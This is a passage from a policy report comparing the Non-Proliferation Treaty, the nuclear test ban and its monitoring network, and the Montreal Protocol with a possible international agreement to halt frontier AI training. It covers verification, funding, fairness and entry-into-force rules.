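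The IAEA's board has reported six governments to the Security Council over breaches of safeguards: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Most were dictatorships with hostile neighbours or hostile relations with the United States. A stronger disarmament clause or a larger technical fund probably would not have stopped Saddam Hussein's programme.

Sceptics attribute most of the treaty's success to American protection and pressure. There is good evidence for this in the countries that came closest to building weapons. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 and gave up a French reprocessing plant the next year, after Washington threatened the relationship its defence depended on. Taiwan closed its weapons programme in 1988, also under American pressure. As the treaty neared UN approval in 1968, a State Department analyst warned that countries could legally come close to having a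 weapon and then withdraw. According to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), the analyst concluded that the United States had to keep a global presence so that vulnerable countries would not feel pressed to decide for themselves.

But protection does not explain every case. Sweden and Switzerland had explored nuclear weapons and belonged to no alliance, yet they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Dozens of developing countries had no American guarantee and never tried to build a bomb, though many had neither the means nor a reason to want one. Those countries gave up nothing by complying, so their compliance is little evidence of whether fairness or pressure leads states to comply.

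The Additional Protocol offers a better test because states could choose whether to accept its stricter inspections, decades after the nuclear powers had made their promises. If resentment made states less willing, the strongest critics of the nuclear powers should have refused. The six governments that complained in 2026 call themselves the New Agenda Coalition and have pressed for disarmament since 1998. Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa have the protocol in force, and Brazil and Egypt do not. That is two-thirds of the coalition, compared with about three-quarters of all the treaty's members, but six states are too few to show a difference.

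Brazil and Egypt are nevertheless the clearest cases of unfairness affecting a decision. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy ruled out accepting further restrictions under the NPT until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. Egypt objects to stricter inspection while Israel remains outside the treaty. Both may also have other motives. Brazil has tried to shield the design of its centrifuges from inspectors, so it may be protecting trade secrets, and Egypt's complaint is as much about a rival's weapons as about principle. A government that refuses for commercial or security reasons can easily present its refusal as a protest against unfairness.

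Industrial states cared about a narrower kind of fairness, which was equal treatment with their competitors. West Germany feared that inspections would put its companies at a disadvantage to French ones, and Japan delayed ratification until 1976 while it sought terms as favourable as Euratom's. Changes to the inspection system answered many of these concerns, and both countries joined. Equal treatment probably did more than any progress towards abolishing nuclear weapons to bring in the states that inspections needed to cover.

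Fairness thus seems to have mattered mainly when governments had to take on new obligations, in 1968, in 1995 and with the protocol. There is little sign that it affected how faithfully they kept existing ones. For AI, this suggests that concessions would be most useful before states sign an agreement or tighten its rules. Drafters could probably not win acceptance with few concessions and then rely on goodwill to fix the agreement's weaknesses later. Experts cited by L'Orient Today fear that repeated failures may yet lead some non-nuclear states to doubt that the treaty protects them, which would make fairness and security hard to separate.

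### Limits of the comparison with AI

Nuclear inspectors track a physical material that is hard to make, emits radiation and cannot be copied. The amount needed for a bomb has not changed much since 1945, and a swab from a building can reveal enriched uranium long after the equipment has gone. Inspectors verifying a halt to AI training could count chips, but they could not tell from a chip what someone computed on it last month, and an operator could delete the records. Anyone who obtains the finished model can copy it in minutes. As training became more efficient, an AI inspectorate would also have to keep revising its equivalent of the 8-kilogram threshold for plutonium, and members would dispute each change.

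A training halt would also differ from the NPT in whom it inspects. The NPT requires inspections of states without nuclear weapons and exempts the military programmes of states that have them. A training halt would have to begin with inspections of American and Chinese data centres, which belong mostly to private companies with valuable secrets. Euratom's arguments over industrial espionage would apply more strongly, because inspectors would be looking at the companies' main product. The arrangement would be less unequal than the NPT in one respect, since the frontier states would have to stop too. But they would keep the most capable existing models and nearly all the chips, and countries without either would probably see this as another privileged club.

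The benefits of AI would be harder to share safely than those of nuclear power. A country can run a power reactor on imported fuel without enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, the two steps that lead most directly to a bomb. Suppliers can therefore sell reactors while withholding the technology for those steps, and Russia, which supplied Iran's Bushehr plant, takes back its spent fuel. A capable AI model cannot be divided as neatly, because a system that helps a hospital might also help someone hack into its computers.

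The closest equivalent to returnable fuel is remote access to a model on its developer's servers, which the developer can monitor and withdraw. A government that wants independence would distrust this arrangement for the same reason Iran wanted its own enrichment plant. Help with testing models and detecting cyberattacks, or narrow tools for medicine and farming, would be safer to give permanently and closer to what the IAEA's technical programme offers. Developing countries have accepted that kind of help for decades, but the treaty also promised that they could develop nuclear energy themselves. A training halt could not make a comparable promise about frontier AI.

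## The nuclear test ban and its worldwide monitoring network

In 1995, the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty set a 1996 target for a ban on nuclear testing, and negotiators met it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions, and 71 states signed it on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature. Persico (2026), in *Tonga ratifies nuclear test ban treaty amid China missile debacle*, counts 188 signatories and 179 ratifications, the latest from Tonga in July 2026.

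The treaty is still not in force because nine of the 44 named states that must ratify it have not done so. Its monitoring network has nevertheless been producing evidence for twenty years. The network needs equipment in 89 countries, most of which have never had nuclear weapons, so it is the clearest case of verification that physically depends on many states.

### Four kinds of sensor

An underground explosion sends waves through rock that seismic stations can record thousands of kilometres away. Sound from an explosion at sea carries so far through water that the planned network needs only eleven hydroacoustic stations. Infrasound stations record air-pressure waves too low in frequency for people to hear, such as those from an explosion in the atmosphere.

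These sensors show where and when an explosion happened, but they also pick up mining blasts. Radionuclide stations therefore draw air through filters to catch radioactive particles, and half of them are also meant to detect xenon, a gas that can seep out of an underground test. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's 2009 Nuclear Test* notes that scientists consider radioactive material the only proof that an explosion was nuclear.

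The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs the network from Vienna. It is formally a preparatory commission until the treaty takes effect. The table uses figures from CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

| Facility | What it detects | Planned | Certified by end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic stations | Waves in the ground | 170 | 155 |
| Hydroacoustic stations | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
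| Infrasound stations | Very low sound in the air | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide stations | Radioactive particles and gases | 80 | 73 |
| Laboratories | Radioactivity in samples from the stations | 16 | 14 |
| **Total** | | **337** | **307** |

Stations send their readings to a data centre in Vienna in near real time. Computers and analysts there work out where and when each event happened, and the centre passes the raw readings and its analysis to the member states. Governments judge for themselves whether an event was a nuclear test. Under Article IV, reprinted in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), all parties have an equal right to verification, regardless of their wealth or technical ability.

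Governments get little use from their right to seismic readings if they employ nobody who can interpret them. Since 2022 the CTBTO has been trying to give every member a working national data centre. By the end of 2025, 17 states had set up or revived one, and 19 had received equipment. The CTBTO also supplies analysis software and trains staff.

Host states own and operate the stations, but the CTBTO pays to build, run and maintain most of them. The treaty lets a host pay for construction itself and deduct the cost from its dues, up to half of them each year. Members can also use the readings for purposes other than detecting nuclear tests. Twenty-two states have agreements to use them in tsunami warnings, and scientists use them to study marine life and the climate.

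Hosts of the 120 auxiliary seismic stations, which back up the 50 primary ones, have a worse arrangement because they must pay for routine upkeep. The CTBTO reports that this is a significant challenge in developing countries whose stations don't belong to a larger national network. The European Union, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan have provided support, and two Indonesian stations resumed work in 2025. An AI verification regime could have similar gaps if it gave poor countries duties without funding.

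### North Korea's six tests

North Korea has carried out every nuclear test since 1998, and the network detected all of them. The yields below come from a 2018 paper by Yao and colleagues, as reproduced in core-man's *North Korea Nuclear Tests*. Most of the detection figures come from CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*.

| Date | Estimated yield, in kilotons of TNT | What the network recorded |
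|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 0.48 | 22 seismic stations; xenon in Canada two weeks later |
| 25 May 2009 | 7.7 ± 2.0 | More than 60 seismic stations |
| 12 February 2013 | 13.5 ± 4.1 | 94 seismic and two infrasound stations; xenon in Japan and Russia |
| 6 January 2016 | 11.4 ± 4.4 | Seismic waves similar in place and size to those of 2013 |
| 9 September 2016 | 18.0 ± 5.9 | Seismic waves |
| 3 September 2017 | 109.4 ± 48.6 | More than 100 facilities |

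North Korea's 2006 nuclear test had about a thirtieth of the force of the Hiroshima bomb, and the network was only 60 per cent operational. A station at Yellowknife, 7,500 kilometres away, still detected radioactive gas from the explosion. In 2013, member states had data on North Korea's test before the country announced it. The Arms Control Association attributes the improvement in detection since 2006 largely to the growing number of stations and the growing size of the explosions.

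The network is better at detecting explosions than at measuring their size. South Carolina Public Radio (2017) reported independent estimates of 120 to 160 kilotons for the 2017 test, while the CTBTO's range was 100 to 600 kilotons. A small uncertainty in seismic magnitude produces a large uncertainty in the estimated yield. This matters little for the treaty, because it bans nuclear explosions of every size.

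It is also harder to prove that an explosion was nuclear than to locate it. CTBTO's account mentions xenon for only two of North Korea's six tests, and by one estimate the country contained more than 99.9 per cent of the radioactive material from its 2009 test. The treaty allows inspectors to visit the site, but only once it enters into force. North Korea announced its tests, so no inspection was needed to establish what had happened, but this would be harder to settle if a government denied testing.

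The network mattered more to governments without their own seismologists and satellites than to the United States, because it gave them evidence that didn't depend on trusting Washington. The United States would arguably have known about these tests anyway, and the US Geological Survey published its own measurement in 2017. North Korea was not part of the treaty and hosted no stations, but stations in other countries provided evidence of its tests.

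### What early building achieved

Signatories agreed to pay for the monitoring network because Article IV requires the verification regime to be ready on the day the treaty takes effect. They set up the preparatory commission in November 1996, and its staff began work in Vienna the following March. *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities* dates the first certified facilities to 2000. It took about a decade after governments agreed on the text to build a useful network, and 30 of the planned facilities still lacked certification at the end of 2025.

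This is good evidence for the lead-time premise. If governments had waited for the treaty to enter into force, they would have had no network in 2006 and would still have none today. But most of the network was built after they had agreed on a text that specified the stations and who would pay for them. The case therefore supports starting early on equipment and training for a known task, and is weaker evidence that years of general diplomacy would make governments readier to negotiate.

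The network has also kept operating despite political setbacks. Russia withdrew its ratification of the treaty in 2023, but the CTBTO still trained Russian station operators near Moscow in 2025. China, which has never ratified the treaty, had another infrasound station certified the same year.

The network costs about $139 million a year, including construction and repairs. Members split the bill by the UN's scale of contributions, so rich states pay most of it. The $3 billion that the UN Secretary-General wants for AI capacity would fund the CTBTO for more than twenty years.

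The CTBTO is finding it harder to collect members' dues. By the end of 2025 members had paid about 84 per cent of that year's dues, compared with about 94 per cent a year earlier, and only 104 states had paid in full. The 2026 budget is no larger than the 2025 budget, although the CTBTO had 62 projects under way or completed in 2025 to replace ageing equipment. The European Union's *EU Statement on the occasion of the sixty-seventh session* (2026) expresses concern about the frozen budget and urges all signatories to pay their arrears. Investing early in a monitoring network therefore means paying to run it throughout the wait for a treaty.

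### How the General Assembly rescued the text

Negotiators worked on the treaty for two and a half years in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva forum that decides by consensus. In January 1996 their draft still had 1,200 passages in brackets, each marking a dispute over wording or punctuation. Diplomats from states without nuclear weapons led parts of the negotiations. An Australian led the work on the monitoring system, and a Moroccan led the work on the treaty's future organisation.

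According to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), the five nuclear powers settled significant parts of the treaty's scope and verification among themselves, and the preamble became one of the few places where other states still hoped to have influence. India, which had tested a nuclear device in 1974, wanted the ban tied to a deadline for eliminating nuclear weapons, but the nuclear powers refused.

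India also objected to the entry-into-force rule, under which the treaty could not take effect for any state until India ratified it. According to *History of the Treaty*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), India considered such a rule unprecedented and contrary to customary international law. A United Nations (1996) press release of 30 August quotes the Indian ambassador calling the treaty "merely an extension of the exercise to limit horizontal nuclear proliferation", meaning that it restrained newcomers and left existing arsenals alone.

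On 20 August 1996 India refused its consent, so the conference could not send the text to New York. Australia then submitted the same text to the General Assembly, which votes by majority, as a resolution with 126 sponsors. The Assembly adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions and 19 members not voting (UN General Assembly, *Comprehensive nuclear-test-ban treaty*, 1996). India, Bhutan and Libya voted against, according to a UN press release reprinted by ScienceBlog (1996).

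Of the cases so far, this one best supports engaging many states for their votes. Without the majority there would have been no treaty to sign, no preparatory commission and probably no network. The manoeuvre had a drawback, though. According to UN General Assembly records, Egypt complained there that negotiators might have settled some of the disputes with more time, and it still hasn't ratified the treaty.

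India may have taken this stand out of self-interest as well as principle, since it tested nuclear weapons less than two years later. Its tactics also weakened the bargaining position of the whole non-aligned group of developing countries. The Acronym Institute found that the Western nuclear powers would not discuss a stronger preamble unless India promised to sign.

The day after the vote, a reporter asked the Australian ambassador whether India's objections had left the treaty "dead in the water" (United Nations, *Press Conference by Australia*, 1996). The question was a good one because Australia had left the text unchanged to keep the Geneva compromise intact, and India was still among the states that had to ratify.

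### The list of 44

The treaty takes effect 180 days after all 44 states named in its Annex 2 have ratified it. They are the states that took part in the 1996 session in Geneva and had nuclear power or research reactors on the IAEA's lists. These criteria covered every state with a likely route to a bomb, along with countries such as Bangladesh, Colombia and Zaire. Thirty-five of the 44 have ratified the treaty and remain committed to it.

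The other nine are:

- **Signed but not ratified:** China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States.
- **Neither signed nor ratified:** India, North Korea and Pakistan.
- **Ratified, then withdrew ratification:** Russia.

No state on the list has ratified since Indonesia in 2012, although about twenty others have. Ratifications from outside the list cannot bring the treaty closer to taking effect, and there is little sign that they have put pressure on the nine. Signatories hold regular conferences on entry into force, where they can only urge the missing states to act.

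The missing states also give one another reasons to wait. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the position of the United States, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026). On 30 October 2025 President Trump said the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with Russia and China. He accused both countries of testing in secret, which they deny. AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026) reports a Russian deputy foreign minister's reply that Russia would test only if the United States did so first. Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, wants the United States, Russia and China to ratify together.

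Neither Washington nor Moscow appeared to have carried out its threat by the end of August 2026, when the UN's disarmament chief warned that even contemplating a test was dangerous. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports more than 2,000 test explosions since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. The treaty doesn't fully explain the decline, because the United States had stopped testing in 1992 and the other large nuclear powers were also giving it up before they signed, but it may have made starting again more embarrassing.

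The long list is a weaker argument against requiring breadth than it seems, because nuclear-armed states account for most of the blockage. Seven of the nine missing states have nuclear weapons, counting Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal. Of the 35 listed states without such weapons, 33 have ratified. If the list had named only the nuclear-armed states, the treaty would still be waiting, since only Britain and France have ratified and not withdrawn. Requiring breadth added two holdouts, Egypt and Iran, and gave India a grievance.

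If the treaty had needed ratification by any 44 states, it would have reached that number by the end of August 1999, according to the CTBTO's ratification dates, and taken effect early in 2000. It would have bound Britain and France at first, and Russia after it ratified in 2000. Inspectors could then have visited sites in those countries, but the six other states that now have nuclear weapons would have remained outside the treaty.

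This is a reason to require as few specific states as possible to join before an AI agreement takes effect. A halt to large training runs could not work without the United States and China, so they would have a veto under any rule. Also requiring the dozen or so other states with many chips, or all UN members, would give each of them a veto. The agreement could instead take effect once the two frontier states and a set number of others had joined, and put trade pressure on the rest.

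### What could carry over to AI

Seismic waves from a nuclear test in North Korea reach Canada and Niger with or without the North Korean government's consent. Training an AI model produces no comparable signal. A data centre's electricity use and heat can reveal that it exists, but not what its chips are computing. A sensor on Kiribati helps to monitor nuclear tests across the Pacific but would detect nothing from a training run in Texas. Small states therefore have no geographical role in verifying a training halt, and inspectors would depend on the states that host or supply the chips.

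A training limit would also be harder to check than a total ban. Monitors would have to measure how much computation a developer had used, whereas the CTBTO only has to establish that an explosion took place. Detecting a violation late would do more harm as well, because a single finished training run might produce the dangerous model, while one nuclear test does not give a country an arsenal.

The closest parallel is in detecting AI incidents. AI agents that break into computers leave traces on the victims' systems, which could be in any country, as Australia found with its health database in 2026. Incident response teams could share these traces through a common centre, and a team in a small state might see the first sign of an attack before it spread elsewhere. Cloud companies would probably see more than most governments, so they would have to take part. The network could not verify a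 halt, but it would give states with little compute a real role in AI safety and some protection in return.

Several of the test ban's arrangements could transfer directly to an AI agreement. Governments could set up and fund a preparatory body when they sign the agreement, instead of waiting for it to take effect. The body could train inspectors, test ways of counting chips and supply national testing units with shared software. It could also pay hosts for the work it asks of them, since experience with the test ban's auxiliary stations shows that this is worth doing.

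The test ban's equal access to data would be much harder to copy for AI. Seismic readings reveal few secrets, but detailed records from a data centre could expose a company's methods or a government's military plans. An AI inspectorate would probably have to publish its conclusions and keep most of the raw evidence confidential, so governments such as Kenya's or Bangladesh's could not check the data themselves, as CTBTO members can, and would have to trust the inspectors.

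The United States and China have hosted monitoring stations for years without ratifying the test ban. A frontier state might similarly accept some monitoring before it accepted a limit on AI. But AI monitoring would be more intrusive, because inspectors would have to enter companies' data centres, while a seismic station reveals nothing about the work inside a weapons laboratory.

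## The Montreal Protocol and the price of universal membership

The nuclear test ban treaty has 179 ratifications but is still not in force. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, took effect in 1989, and every UN member had joined by 2009. Its members gave developing countries extra time to comply and restricted trade with states that stayed out. In 1990 they also agreed to pay developing countries' costs of complying.

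Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise harm living things. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, release chlorine that destroys ozone, and some stay in the air for a century or more. No country can protect only its own share of the ozone layer, and a country that kept making CFCs while others stopped would have gained a cheap industry at their expense. A halt to AI training would similarly tempt countries outside the agreement to keep training.

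### The terms of 1987

Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, estimates that developed countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but used 88 per cent of its CFCs. Developing countries nevertheless signed on the first day, 16 September 1987. The UN Environment Programme's *Status of ratification/accession/acceptance/approval of the agreements* (2004) lists Egypt, Ghana, Kenya, Mexico, Panama, Senegal, Togo and Venezuela among the 24 states that signed that day, along with the European Community.

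The treaty's original terms, in UNEP's *Article 5*, let a developing country postpone each cut by ten years if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person and stayed below that limit. Richer parties promised to "facilitate" aid and access to substitutes, but did not name a sum or set up a fund.

The ceiling allowed China, which had about 1.1 billion people, to use up to 330,000 tonnes a year, more than a third of the world's annual CFC output in the early 1970s. Pfluger cites a projection that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil could double world production from its 1986 level even if all four kept to the rules.

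Article 4 applied the coverage reason by restricting trade with states that stayed outside the treaty. From January 1990, parties had to ban imports of CFCs and halons (related chemicals used in fire extinguishers) from non-parties. They also had to list products containing these chemicals, such as refrigerators, and stop importing those from non-parties too. According to Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*, the purpose was to prevent factories from moving to countries that had not signed.

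### What China and India asked for

China and India refused to sign the Montreal Protocol in 1987. They used a small share of the world's CFCs but had over a third of its people and were building factories. By 1989 China had twelve CFC plants and India had four.

Zhao and Ortolano interviewed officials for *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements* and found that Chinese ministries disagreed about the treaty. The State Planning Commission thought China lacked the money and technology to replace CFCs. The chemical ministry feared imported substitutes would ruin new factories. The ministry responsible for refrigerators wanted to join because Article 4 threatened its exports. The ministries eventually agreed that China would not sign until the treaty guaranteed financial and technical aid, and in 1989 Chinese delegates proposed an international fund.

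India also argued that rich countries had caused the damage and should pay to repair it. It was more worried than China about depending on foreign companies. Western manufacturers held the patents on the substitutes, and Indian officials wanted outright transfer of the technology. A vocal minority of the public saw the treaty as "green imperialism". About two-thirds of the Indian users of these chemicals were small or informal businesses, which the government did not know how to identify, let alone convert to the substitutes.

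Parties reopened the treaty in London in June 1990. Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, told the meeting that the 60 existing parties accounted for over 90 per cent of production and consumption. He still thought there could be "no meaningful Protocol" without incentives for countries outside the treaty, according to UNEP's *Report of the Second Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). The table shows how the terms changed.

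| Subject | Terms in 1987 | Terms after London |
|---|---|---|
| **Cuts by developed countries** | Halve CFCs | End CFCs by 2000 |
| **Developing countries** | Ten-year delay | Ten-year delay, and their ability to comply "will depend upon" aid and technology |
| **Money** | A promise to facilitate aid | A Multilateral Fund to meet "all agreed incremental costs" |
| **Technology** | A promise to facilitate access | "Every practicable step" to transfer it on fair terms |
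| **Trade with non-parties** | Restrictions on CFCs, halons and products containing them | The same approach extended to newly listed chemicals |

Incremental costs are the extra costs of complying, such as converting a factory, retraining staff or buying a patent. If inadequate aid kept a developing country from meeting its targets, the country could now notify the other parties, who could not start non-compliance proceedings against it until they had met to consider the matter. India did not get free technology transfer, but it got a formal link between the support rich countries provided and the compliance they could demand.

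The parties gave the Fund $160 million for 1991 to 1993, which could rise by up to $80 million as more countries joined. Negotiators in London understood this to mean mainly China and India, though the clause does not name them. Margaret Thatcher offered at least $9 million from Britain, and $15 million if other major consumers joined. The Los Angeles Times article *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (1990) reports that China announced it would recommend joining, and that India followed a day later after heated talks over technology.

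China acceded to the Protocol on 14 June 1991. The next week, the parties raised the Fund by $40 million to $200 million, a figure confirmed in UNEP's *Decision III/22*. In Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament, a minister reports China's decision and the increase together. India acceded on 19 June 1992. Both countries accepted the London Amendment on the same day as the original treaty, so neither was bound by the 1987 terms alone.

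### Money, markets and substitutes

The economist Scott Barrett gives the best-known explanation of why so many states joined. No world government can enforce a treaty, so he argues that a successful one has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no state gains by leaving or staying out. This is hard to achieve for the ozone layer, because a state that stays out gets the same protection without cutting its own use of ozone-depleting chemicals.

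Trade restrictions can change that calculation. When a treaty has few members, an outsider loses few customers. Once most of its trading partners have joined, staying out costs more than complying, and each new member increases the pressure on the rest. In Barrett's account, the threat to restrict trade was also credible, because without restrictions factories would have moved abroad and undone the members' cuts. Payments then helped countries that would otherwise still have lost by joining.

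James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that countries would have made most of their cuts in the late 1980s without the treaty, and that richer countries cut more. This is a reasonable criticism of claims about the treaty's first members, but it does not explain why China and India, which had decided against joining, joined after the terms improved.

Pfluger ranks payments and technology above the threat of trade sanctions as incentives for those two countries. Zhao and Ortolano also call the Fund the main incentive for China. Drawing on their research, Pfluger compares two Chinese industries. Refrigerator makers exported their products, so they had a commercial reason to switch. Small foam makers sold mainly at home, so foreign trade rules hardly affected them, and they switched when the Fund paid for it.

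The dates when states joined don't show how much each cause mattered elsewhere. According to UNEP's list, nearly 60 states joined in 1992 and 1993, compared with just over 20 in the previous two years. A ban on exporting CFCs to non-parties took effect in January 1993, which suggests that trade pressure worked. But the Fund was also starting to pay for projects then, and several of the new parties were states that had just emerged from Yugoslavia, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union.

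The importance of substitutes is easier to see with methyl bromide, a pesticide that Chinese farmers used widely and for which China had no substitute. The parties added it to the treaty in 1992 through the Copenhagen Amendment. China was already receiving money from the Fund, but its agriculture ministry and tobacco monopoly opposed ratification, and China did not accept the amendment until April 2003. Zhao and Ortolano write that the delay was made worse by a rule that China had to ratify before it could get more aid, which it needed to test alternatives before deciding whether to ratify.

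The Fund also influenced states' behaviour after they had joined. To receive money, a government had to write a national plan, create an office to run it and report its figures each year. China missed its own voluntary targets for 1996, changed its methods and met the first compulsory limit on CFCs in 1999. In 1998 it began to receive money for its whole halon industry in yearly instalments, each conditional on meeting that year's target.

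Donors to the Protocol's Multilateral Fund did not always pay on time. At the 1992 meeting in Copenhagen, a speaker complained that a great many countries had not paid, according to UNEP's *Report of the 4th Meeting of the Parties*, and in December 1994 the Fund was almost $10 million short for eligible projects. Sharma (1995), in *The phase continues*, wrote that India had expected about $2 billion and received just over $10 million. The $2 billion was never an agreed figure, but funding did start slowly. Some experts told Zhao and Ortolano that rich countries lost interest once developing countries had ratified. Non-nuclear states have a similar complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but recipients of the Fund could point to a budget and a schedule of payments.

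### The CFC-11 violation

China reported that it had ended CFC production in 2007, and the deadline for all developing countries to do so was 2010. In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, reported in *Nature* that somebody was still making CFC-11, a gas used to make foam. Its concentration in the air was falling only about half as fast as before 2012. The team calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, and concluded that old refrigerators and buildings could not account for the increase.

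The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found foam companies in several Chinese provinces that said they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked better. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced the emissions using air measurements from Jeju in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. They attributed about 7,000 tonnes a year of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. This was at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. Nobody could locate the rest, because few stations can detect emissions from much of Asia, Africa and South America.

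The Chinese government questioned the scale of the problem but inspected more than a thousand companies, closed illegal producers and tightened its controls. By 2019 emissions from eastern China and worldwide had fallen to about their levels before the increase. China had reputational and probably financial reasons to act. In 2013 the Fund had agreed to pay China up to $385 million to end production of another group of chemicals by 2030, according to ACHR News' *Agreement Will Eliminate China's Production of HCFCs* (2013).

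The episode exposed gaps in the treaty's monitoring. Parties report their own production, and the treaty gives no inspectorate the right to check factories. The Fund had paid to close plants but had no lasting system to check that production did not resume elsewhere. The illegal producers operated for about five years before scientists published evidence from stations built for research rather than enforcement. Afterwards the parties asked their experts to identify where more stations were needed.

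An AI agreement could not tolerate a delay like that. The ozone layer could recover from five years of illegal foam, but a hidden cluster of 1,000 advanced chips could exceed the training limit in MIRI's draft agreement in less than two weeks. The illegal foam came from small private firms whose government had already banned it. Likewise, a government's signature on an AI agreement would not stop a hidden training run unless its officials could find and close the site.

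### How much membership cost

The Multilateral Fund disbursed more than $3.7 billion between 1991 and November 2017, or about $140 million a year, according to UNEP's *Countries commit US$540 million for continued work under the Montreal Protocol* (2017). Its published budgets for 1991 to 2026 add up to $6.2 billion, but that overstates the cost because unspent money from one budget can be counted again in the next. For example, about $429 million of the $965 million budget for 2024 to 2026 comes from contributions due for the previous three years and other earlier sources, according to UNEP's *Decision XXXV/1*.

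The UN's proposed AI fund has a target of $3 billion, about four-fifths of what the ozone fund disbursed in its first 27 years. This comparison overstates the AI fund's relative size, because a dollar in 1991 bought more than twice what it buys now. The $3 billion is also only a target, and the fund appears to have no pledges so far. Neither figure includes what companies and richer governments spent on their own.

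The ozone fund pays for specific factories to stop using specific chemicals, so an expert panel can estimate the cost before governments negotiate each budget. The AI fund would instead pay for skills, equipment and access, and no treaty would oblige recipients to do anything in return, so governments could spend the whole $3 billion without bringing a training halt closer.

If a halt agreement covered "all agreed incremental costs", as the ozone treaty does, the bill could be far larger. The ozone fund can pay for costs such as idle plants and equipment retired early. A single gigawatt data centre costs tens of billions of dollars, and states outside the frontier are planning more than twenty gigawatts of capacity. MIRI's draft would limit the losses, because owners could keep running existing models on their chips. But a government that expected to host frontier training could still claim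 compensation for lost investment, and drafters would have to decide whether to allow such claims.

### Which lesson fits AI

The Montreal Protocol became universal after the main producers had agreed to cut their own output. Because they had accepted limits themselves, they could then, with some credibility, offer money to outsiders and threaten to restrict their trade. The United States and China have reached no such agreement on AI, and engaging other states cannot produce one. Without one, a fund for the Global South would have no restrictions to help countries meet.

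The ozone negotiations also support one of the main arguments for bringing in other states early. Adan warned that late entrants may reject terms that others have written, and China and India did so. The founders could start without them because the damage built up slowly enough that a few years' delay was not disastrous. They also kept reopening the treaty and added funding they had left out in 1987. A halt would leave less time for such corrections, so its drafters would do better to settle the terms for likely data-centre hosts before the first text is final.

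China's accession offers modest support for the lead-time premise. A professor at Peking University began studying ozone depletion in 1984, and her work helped persuade officials to send observers to a UNEP meeting in 1986. China joined in 1991. The scientific contact began early and cost little, and the main bargaining over money took only about a year. Early support for researchers in countries such as India and Brazil could play a similar role in AI safety, without requiring years of diplomacy with every government.

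The Fund is also a better model for sharing power than the council in MIRI's draft. Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on its executive committee. If they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of each group, so neither donors nor recipients can impose a decision on the other, and no single state has a veto. Such a committee could control an AI agreement's money and technical help even if the two frontier states kept control of its training limits.

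Penalties would be harder to copy. Refusing to sell chips to non-members is a good equivalent of the ban on exporting CFCs, but restricting the goods that non-members sell is much less practical. The ozone parties considered banning products that were made with CFCs but did not contain them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs, and decided in 1993 that such a ban was not feasible. The import ban that Trager and colleagues proposed for uncertified countries would face the same difficulty.

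The biggest difference between the Montreal Protocol and a halt on AI development is that refrigerators work without CFCs. Chemical companies were investing in substitutes by 1990, and their customers did not care which gas kept their food cold. The danger that an AI halt is meant to prevent comes from greater general ability, which is also what developers are selling. No known product offers the same ability without the danger. If researchers found one, it would be a reason to end the halt.

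For many users, existing models could partly substitute for new frontier systems. A clinic or farm adviser in Ghana may have more need of a reliable existing model in the local language, and a halt agreement could leave such models available and pay to improve them. States with little compute might therefore give up frontier training in return for fairly small payments. The companies and armed forces of the frontier states would find it much harder to make do with existing models. Paying states to participate, as the ozone treaty does, would therefore work best on the states whose participation a halt needs least.

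Substitutes may also have to be replaced. Manufacturers first replaced many CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which still damage the ozone layer, though less. The parties later had to phase out HCFCs too, and the $385 million promised to China in 2013 was to end its HCFC production. India had worried in 1990 about paying to adopt chemicals that it would soon have to abandon. A government that accepted smaller AI models in place of frontier ones would risk having to give those up as well, because better algorithms could make them dangerous too.

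## The nuclear weapon ban and the seabed regime

The founders of the Montreal Protocol included the main producers of CFCs. Two other agreements had the support of most governments but not of leading powers. In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it. In 1982, 130 states adopted a convention that included rules for mining the deep seabed. The United States rejected those rules, and in 1994 the majority gave up much of what it had won in them. Advocates of engagement who expect broad support to influence the United States and China on AI have to explain both cases.

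### A ban without the nuclear powers

At the 2010 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear-weapon states rejected calls to negotiate the elimination of their arsenals, and some governments and campaigners decided to go ahead without those states. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what nuclear explosions do to people. The Red Cross movement and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition of non-governmental organisations, backed a short treaty that would prohibit the weapons first and leave most of the details of dismantling them for later.

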